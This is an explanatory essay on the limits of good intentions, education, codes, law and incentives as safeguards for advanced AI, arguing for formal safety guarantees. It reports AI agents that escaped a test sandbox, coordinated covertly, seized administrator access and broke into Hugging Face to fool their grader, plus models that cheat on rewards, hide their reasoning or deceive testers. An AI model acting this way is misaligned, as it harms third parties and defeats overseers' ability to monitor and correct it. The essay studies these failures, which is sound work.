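# Limits of good intentions, education, industry codes, legislation and incentives as safeguards for advanced AI

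## Why safeguards that usually work may not be enough

Advanced AI today consists mainly of general-purpose systems trained on very large amounts of text, images and code. These systems can write software, work through scientific problems and hold a conversation, although nobody programmed each skill separately. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and use other software along the way. The companies that train the most capable systems are called frontier developers.

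A safeguard is anything people put in place to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Familiar examples are developers' good intentions, better education, industry codes of conduct, laws, and financial incentives to be careful. A group of researchers around Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that each of these can fail, although people usually assume in public discussion that they are enough. The group holds that systems able to cause irreversible harm need guarantees like those that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

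The harms in question are accidents, misuse and loss of control. Accidents are harms that nobody intended. They often come from a gap between what a developer asked for and what the developer wanted. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that an open-ended task requires a formal statement of what success means, and that it is hard to write one without leaving a substantial gap. Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to cause. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) discusses a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from AI-controlled drones.

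Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. The usual explanation of why this might happen is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so no malice is required. As Russell put it in the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) analyzes one version of this scenario, in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. In this model, six conditions must all hold: such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the first system, containment fails, human attempts to give the system safe goals fail, the system does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing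 deters it. Scholars dispute several of these, including whether such self-improvement is possible.

It can be hard to tell an accident from a loss of control. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) recounts a debate in which Etzioni and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed about whether the cause was rogue AI or human error.

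Some of these harms would leave no chance to learn from them. Engineering has often improved through failure. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. After those collapses, people could study the wreckage and build again. Nobody can recall a contagious virus after its release, and human extinction would leave nobody to draw lessons. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents extinction as the expected result of building superhuman AI with present methods. It also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance at 10% within 20 years and on another occasion at more than 50%. These numbers are rough personal judgements, as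 the gap between Hinton's two figures suggests.

### Five social safeguards, and what a guarantee is

Good intentions are the wish of developers and their staff to avoid harm, so far as it shapes their decisions. Education teaches engineers, managers, officials and users to recognise risks and take them seriously. Industry codes are rules that companies write for themselves. They include voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty of their own, and safety frameworks, in which a frontier developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it will respond to them. Legislation consists of rules that a state makes and can enforce through inspectors, courts and penalties. Economic incentives change what careful conduct costs or earns, for example through liability for damage, insurance premiums or the loss of customers.

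Real proposals often combine these safeguards. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma would require AI engineers to hold a licence, which takes legislation, and would then have the profession set and enforce its own standards, which relies on codes and education. Sharma (2025) turns to the profession partly because government, even at its best, lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone, and because plaintiffs have had little success suing technology companies.

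All five safeguards act on people and organisations. For example, a fine reduces harm only if a manager fears it and gives an instruction, an engineer follows the instruction, and the instruction makes the system safer. Any of these steps can fail, and the last can fail even when everyone is honest and obedient, because the engineer may not know how to make the system safe.

A guarantee is a checkable claim that the system itself stays within a stated safety limit, given stated assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro give examples such as a lock that opens only for the correct key and an aircraft that cannot fly into a building. In their scheme, the hardware would run only software that comes with a proof that it complies (proof-carrying code), so obedience would no longer depend on "fear of sanctions from a court".

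Someone still has to require the guarantee, however. Tegmark and Omohundro would have governments make every manufacturer of sufficiently powerful hardware install the checks, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them. The proposal therefore still relies on legislation, but the law would require evidence about what the system can and cannot do, whereas today it might require a developer to take reasonable care or publish a safety plan.

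### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to a December 2012 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, and to the paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). Omohundro argued that military and economic pressures push people to build autonomous systems quickly, and that designers under such pressure will want systems that act more or less rationally. On Omohundro's account, rational systems tend towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency unless designed very carefully. Omohundro proposed formal methods as the remedy, which prove properties of hardware and software. Engineers would apply them first to limited systems and then, in stages, to more powerful ones.

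A companion post, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), proposed that early proofs should show that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions, and limits its self-improvement so that these constraints survive. Omohundro warned that a theorem is only as good as the model behind it, and that proofs about a physical system can at most bound the probability of failure, since even a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory.

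Russell (2019) opens a chapter of *Human Compatible* on "provably beneficial" AI by saying that good intentions, educational initiatives, industry codes, legislation and economic incentives are not enough when the future of humanity is at stake. He writes, "All of these are fallible, and they often fail." In such situations, he continues, people look to precise definitions and mathematical proofs for "incontrovertible guarantees". Russell calls proof a good start, but he also asks for assurance that what is guaranteed is what people want and that the proof's assumptions are true. He describes "provably beneficial" as "an aspiration rather than a promise".

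Tegmark and Omohundro went further in the subtitle of their 2023 paper, where they called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). They saw little sign that the regulations governments were drafting would withstand competitive pressure. They also thought the main technical approach at the time, training AI systems to follow human preferences more closely, was inadequate on its own, especially because malicious users can obtain openly released models.

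A year later Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It accepts either a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, and it makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro are among its seventeen authors. The four works are thus closely related, and their agreement should count as one position that has developed over time, with some variation in the strength of the proposed guarantees.

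In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, proposed that the leading companies slow their pace to leave time for safety work. In his reply, as reported in InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell returned to the comparison with aviation, saying that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year.

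### The argument step by step

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible.
2. Each social safeguard fails at a rate that matters when the harm is irreversible.
3. People do not reliably catch these failures in time.
4. Better assurance is attainable.
5. Therefore, governments should require that assurance for systems able to cause irreversible harm.

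The claim that a failure could be irreversible rests on fewer assumptions than its critics sometimes suppose. Someone who thinks runaway self-improvement is impossible can still accept it, because an engineered virus could also do irreversible harm.

A safeguard that works nearly every time can still be too weak if it has to work very often. Russell illustrated this with driving in a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel and could make a fatal mistake in any of them, but normally does not. A self-driving car that failed in only one second out of a million would sound very reliable, but at the same hours it would have a serious crash about once a month.

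The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose ten developers work for ten years, and each has a 99% chance of getting through any given year without an irreversible failure. The world avoids such a failure only if all 100 developer-years go well. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For n developers, t years and a yearly success rate p, the probability is p^(n×t).

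| Chance that one developer avoids failure in one year | Chance that all ten avoid it for ten years |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 37% |
| 99.9% | about 90% |
| 99.99% | about 99% |
| 99.9999% | about 99.99% |

The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true rates. They also assume that every developer is equally careful. If nine developers each have a 99.99% chance of avoiding failure in a given year and a tenth has only a 95% chance, the chance that all ten avoid failure for ten years drops from 99% to about 59%, almost entirely because of the tenth. A safeguard that depends on each company's character or circumstances therefore has to work on the worst company as well as the typical one.

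The calculation also assumes that developers fail independently, which is probably false, since they copy each other's methods and face the same competitors. If all ten always failed in the same years, there would be ten occasions for disaster instead of a hundred, and the chance of avoiding it would rise to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Shared causes are more worrying when several safeguards are meant to back each other up, because a single pressure can defeat them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

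How low the risk should be is a question of values. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell suggesting that humanity would accept an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 100 million per year. Split equally among ten developers, that would allow each a risk of about 1 in a billion per year. Hinton's lower estimate, 10% over 20 years, is about 0.5% per year, or some 500,000 times Russell's figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) drew a similar contrast with ordinary life, where almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

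It is less clear whether people catch failures in time. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on existing tests may only show that training taught the system to game them. However, in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, test results had shown the model to be deceptive. Catching this failure before release depended on tests that happened to reveal it and a company willing to act on the results. The case shows that people sometimes catch failures,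 but it is only weak evidence that they do so reliably.

Critics most often dispute that better assurance is attainable. A review of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), called the progress in automated proof impressive but still judged leading AI systems too complex to prove anything about, a view it described as an intuition without a strong argument behind it. Proponents accept much of this. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily, and they expect that the powerful systems covered by proofs will mostly not be neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's leading AI. Russell wrote in 2019 that researchers were a long way from any such proof for really intelligent machines in the real world. Automated proof has advanced a great deal since then, but faster provers do not settle what "safe" should mean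 or whether a model of the world is accurate.

Much depends on how much assurance the argument needs. In an interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell acknowledged that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly easy to define for an aircraft. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, had already suggested a way around this difficulty, which was to require developers to show that their systems will not cross a few clearly defined red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Proving that a system is safe in every respect may not be possible for a long time, but making a strong, checkable case that it will not copy itself onto other machines is a much smaller task, and close to what Omohundro asked of early systems in 2013.

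## Good intentions of developers

Developers with good intentions about AI sincerely want it to turn out safe. But they may not know how to make a system safe, may lack the authority to make colleagues listen, or may be unwilling to give up money, time or a lead over rivals. Any one of these problems can allow harm despite their intentions.

Many people at frontier developers do seem to want safety. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon added that executives and senior researchers soften this in the press but voice the same fear privately. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct.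 Such statements deserve more weight than a company's publicity, since Coxon gave up a job to make his, but outsiders can learn little from them about how many colleagues agree.

### What wanting safety leaves open

Competence may be the widest gap at present. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), said that nobody can yet reliably align AI systems and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". An engineer can apply all these techniques conscientiously and still produce an unsafe system.

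Staff who know what should happen may lack the power to make it happen. In 2024 some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new test for catastrophic harm so that GPT-4 Omni could meet its May launch date. Company leaders had set the date and did not move it despite the testers' concern. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before testing began. OpenAI later split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, ahead of an expected stock-market listing, and described this as streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Other staff may have taken over the same work, so the change is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less, but it shows that safety staff have only as much influence as management allows.

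eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon's main fear was that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, would eventually push even a safety-conscious developer into accepting greater risks. He did not think Anthropic was cutting corners. Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses for the sake of safety. Early in 2026 it turned down the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department had another supplier within hours, when OpenAI agreed to let it use OpenAI's models on classified networks. According to OpenAI, the two companies have many of the same concerns.

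Outsiders cannot see a company's intentions, so they have to judge it by its conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades developers on their policies, governance and disclosures. eWeek reports that in the institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI received a C. Both received a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers the dangers Coxon described.

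### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions can fail even when every developer has them and is fairly competent. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered groups in which everyone cares only about the common good and any one member can take a step that affects all the others. They showed that if each member acts on their own judgement, somebody will take such steps more often than is good for the group.

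A single developer can publish the complete files of a powerful model, and nobody can undo it. Suppose that publication would do more harm than good, and that each of N developers will publish only if it judges publication safe. Each makes this judgment wrongly with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, all N judge correctly with probability (1−p)^N, so at least one publishes with probability 1−(1−p)^N. For ten developers who are each right 90% of the time, this is about 65%. To bring that probability below 1%, each of the ten could be wrong only about once in a thousand times.

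*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, called the winner's curse. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the developer who acts tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. Suppose the true value of a step is −1 on some scale, and each developer's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will estimate a positive value about 16% of the time. Among ten developers, the highest estimate averages about +0.5, and the chance that at least one is positive is 82%.

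As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members of such a group from acting alone. Members can follow it by pooling their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can demand stronger evidence than usual before acting, because others have probably considered the same step and held back. They can also defer to a majority or to an institution with authority to decide. If six of the ten developers in the example had to approve publication, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%.

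These figures all assume that developers make mistakes independently, which is as doubtful here as it was for yearly failure rates. Shared information makes developers' errors more alike, which weakens the curse. It also makes voting a weaker remedy, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that everybody shares. The table shows both effects for ten developers who are each wrong 10% of the time. In the middle row, all ten share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise.

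| How the developers' mistakes relate | Harmful step if each decides alone | Harmful step if six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 65% | about 0.015% |
| Shared half of the time | about 38% | about 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

Some critics reject the advice to conform. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. This objection matters inside AI companies, where an employee who publishes a warning against colleagues' wishes is also acting alone. But the employee can withdraw a mistaken warning, with some damage to reputations, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It would therefore be consistent to require agreement before a release and still leave individuals free to warn.

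### Drift inside an organisation

People in one organisation can also lower their standards without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. Engineers found damage after an early flight, analysed it and concluded that the remaining safety margin was enough. Because the shuttle had come back safely, they came to expect the damage, and they later accepted worse damage by the same reasoning. The day before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but managers overruled them.

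Vaughan found nobody in this history who acted in bad faith. People mostly followed the procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. Good intentions offer little protection against this kind of drift, because nobody involved thinks they are choosing to be less safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

As a safety measure, OpenAI tests how well a new model can hack so that it knows which safeguards the model will need. It ran one set of these tests in a sandbox, with certain safeguards turned off to show the models' full ability. In July 2026, agents in the tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

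OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signals. In May, agents that could not reach files they needed began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store. Around 26 May an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were already probing Hugging Face for weaknesses that month, although OpenAI says it has no evidence that its agents' use of the platform in May was connected to the July breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call traced the alert to agents moving through the network but decided the test could continue.

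By 5 July, responders had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

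METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They also believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but the investigators understood that OpenAI had never built that check.

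The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records. Their scope excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. Public knowledge of decisions by OpenAI's staff therefore comes largely from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to journalists.

The incident partly resembles Vaughan's case. Staff saw several anomalies, explained or repaired each one, and continued testing. The decision of 27 June fits the pattern best. However, drift in Vaughan's sense requires people to know about a deviation and grow used to it, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. If so, part of the problem was that one group did not learn what another knew. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have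 led to an earlier response.

### What the staff warnings show

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the same story, adds that outside researchers had reported security flaws to OpenAI and said that the company at first disregarded their reports.

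OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

The emails are good evidence that employees were concerned and that a deadline outweighed their concern. The two employees meant well and their worry proved justified, but they lacked the authority to slow the tests. The executives were not necessarily indifferent to harm, since they may have thought the risk was small or that a delay would also do damage. Journalists look for warnings that came true, so this case may not be typical, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails proved groundless.

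Better monitoring might well have helped. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company had not applied them to these tests. A sincere wish for safety did not ensure that anyone checked whether the tests needed the same protection.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and wrote that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that the company's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. If he is right, well-meaning people who work by trial and error will keep having accidents, and the method becomes unacceptable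 once a single accident could be irreversible.

Robinson also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, though he had worked there for only three and a half years. A company's good intentions depend on particular people, who may soon leave if the company is young and has high turnover. When the most worried employees resign in protest, they warn the public but have less influence on the company's next decision.

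### Fears about unreleased models

By late November, concern inside Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Some insiders expect researchers to solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

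The sources described two technical difficulties. Developers train models partly by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a misleading version. Caring more would not solve either problem, because developers lack the necessary competence. The employees also feared that executives might choose profit over safety, they told Mills.

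OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. A spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, because the model that contributed most to the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

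Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many employees hold these views or how much each source had seen. In their replies, however, the companies do not dispute that the problem is hard, and Anthropic says that the hardest safety work lies ahead.

### Where intentions make the difference

One argument for relying on developers' intentions is that nobody can write a rule for every situation in a new field, and a developer often learns of a danger before any official could. What happens then depends on what the people making the decision want. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if abilities advanced faster than safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic, usually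 the more cautious of the two, had just said that its own most capable models needed no pause if developers followed certain safeguards. OpenAI's slowdown came about a month after the Hugging Face break-in, so embarrassment and fear of regulation may have contributed to the decision, along with conscience.

OpenAI also chose to let outsiders examine the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that the company invited them back twice and shared more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They call this an excellent precedent for independent investigation. But access that depends on goodwill can put pressure on the people who receive it. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried, as they wrote and edited, that their findings might discourage other developers from inviting investigators at all.

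Intentions also affect who speaks up. Without employees willing to talk, outsiders would know little about the ignored emails or the fears over unreleased models. But employees' willingness to talk depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that in the autumn OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The public record does not settle which account is right. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers also say their dismissal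 will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues who cannot see the evidence have to guess what would happen to them if they spoke up.

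## Education and professional ethics

Developers who want safety may not know how to achieve it, and teaching them is the obvious remedy. In debates about AI, "education" covers four activities. Technical safety training teaches engineers to find hazards, test for them and limit the damage. Ethics teaching helps people notice moral problems in their work and reason about them. Through oaths and codes of conduct, individuals promise to behave in certain ways, much as companies do in their own codes. Public information makes voters, customers and officials aware of the risks, so that they can demand precautions.

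Technical education makes a system safer only if an engineer learns a method that works, sees where it applies, finds time to use it and gets the product changed as a result. For AI the first condition may be the hardest to meet, because nobody yet has a reliable method of alignment to teach. Students may also neglect the methods that do exist. In interviews for *Harnessing AI for a safer world*, from the Royal Academy of Engineering's Engineering X programme in Britain, university lecturers said that AI students tend to prefer hands-on building to formal methods.

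For an ethics course to affect an AI system, a former student has to recognise a problem years later, decide to act, and persuade someone with authority. Deciding and persuading are more likely to fail than recognising the problem, because students learn without a product deadline or a boss. An oath relies on a person's resolve, so it is most likely to fail when keeping it would mean losing a job or a lead over rivals. Public information requires the most steps. Readers must change their minds and care enough to vote or complain, politicians or customers must respond, and a developer must alter a system. Many people probably form an opinion but never act on it.

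### Ethics codes and courses

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics that it intends as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then considered 11 situations, most of them taken from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

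The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

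With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, and the other group spent only a few minutes with the code. However, the participants only said what they would do, with no salary or promotion at stake, and real pressure would probably make a code less effective.

Students may learn more from familiar cases than from principles. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Those 19 may have differed in other ways, such as following the news more closely. McNamara and his co-authors recount that in the real case, Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. Ethics courses mainly try to teach people to recognise such problems, which these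 engineers had already done.

Full courses do somewhat better than a page of principles. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for scientists and found a modest overall benefit, with the best results from interactive, case-based courses. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) pooled 66 studies covering 106 courses and about 10,000 participants, and found that newer courses worked better than older ones. These studies mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and answers to written dilemmas, which students practise in the courses.

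Ethics instruction has a weaker record in business. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* covers 25 programmes and reports minimal impact on perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A later review, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, found focused professional workshops especially effective, but also found considerable problems with the measures evaluators use.

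Training can even backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that its intervention did not have the intended effect and seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise. It also cites evidence that courses on research conduct can leave people overconfident about handling ethical problems, and suggests that reforming researchers' workplaces may work better.

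### What studies of AI courses measure

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure what students know or how they feel. In *The World of AI* (2025), a course for first-year engineers, average scores on responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a public course after which 30 survey respondents rated their own understanding at about 6 out of 10, up from about 4 before it. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) relies on self-reported confidence from students in one class, with no comparison group, and warns that the results do not prove the teaching worked. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) reports an average survey rating of 4.65 out of 5 for engagement with judging AI in its course.

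*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken an ethics or professionalism course felt more able to deal with ethical issues and believed more strongly that workplaces respond to concerns. They also leaned slightly more towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve any problem. Among respondents who had met an ethical problem at work, the more confident were more likely to say they had acted on it.

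This is a hopeful sign, but people may have become confident because they acted, rather than acted because they were confident. The belief that workplaces respond may also be mistaken. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring received a reply about release dates.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) compared the ethical concerns of 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States with where they applied for jobs. Nearly all came from universities that required some ethics teaching. Respondents ranked pay highest among six listed considerations and ethical concerns lowest. When the researchers showed respondents that a company they had applied to was involved in a practice they had voiced concern about, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply. Many of the others mentioned money, prestige or a poor job market,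 and a common argument was that somebody else would take the job anyway.

The survey had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show that the teaching achieved nothing. The respondents were also volunteers who reported their own applications. 22% of respondents felt strong concern about working for a company that violates privacy, but they guessed that only 1% of their field felt the same. People who wrongly believe they are alone are less likely to speak up, and a course could usefully correct that belief with little effort.

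### Oaths and moral reminders

In 2018 Oren Etzioni drafted a Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners. The best-known evidence that such moral reminders work was an experiment published by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in 2008. They gave 229 people a set of number puzzles and told them that two participants, drawn at random, would earn $10 for each puzzle they reported solving. Beforehand, some participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books from high school. When the experimenters could check the answer sheets, both groups averaged about 3.1 solved puzzles. When participants could take their sheets away and cheat safely, the book group claimed an average of 4.22 and the Commandments group 2.77, so the reminder seemed to eliminate cheating.

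In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories, people who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than the others (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). In the original experiment, they claimed 1.45 fewer. A general reminder of morality evidently has little or no effect on cheating in this setting.

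A specific promise can do more. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) relates these findings to the oaths that some business graduates and all Dutch bankers take, and notes that earlier studies had mixed results.

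Gains of this size would be useful in tax collection, where the total matters, but much less useful when one broken promise could cause irreversible harm. The players also made their decision soon after taking the oath and knew exactly what honesty required. An AI researcher's oath would have to hold for years, and a promise to do no harm gives little guidance when colleagues sincerely disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

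### Informing people about the risks

Information about AI risk seems to change opinions only a little, at least among people who already know the field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short pieces on AI safety and became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show a definite effect. They liked an excerpt by Russell best. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar survey, which asked an audience at Harvard how likely an AI catastrophe was and whether preventing one should be a global priority. Such opinions don't lead directly to laws or safer products. Public information may still matter a great deal over time, because legislators seldom act on a danger that voters have never heard of.

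### Crew resource management

Airlines provide the best evidence that training can change behaviour where safety is at stake. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members saw that fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. After this and similar accidents, NASA and the airlines developed crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. Crews rehearse this in simulators.

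*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of team training for flight crews. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards. The review could not establish that the training had made flying safer. Crashes are so rare that even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

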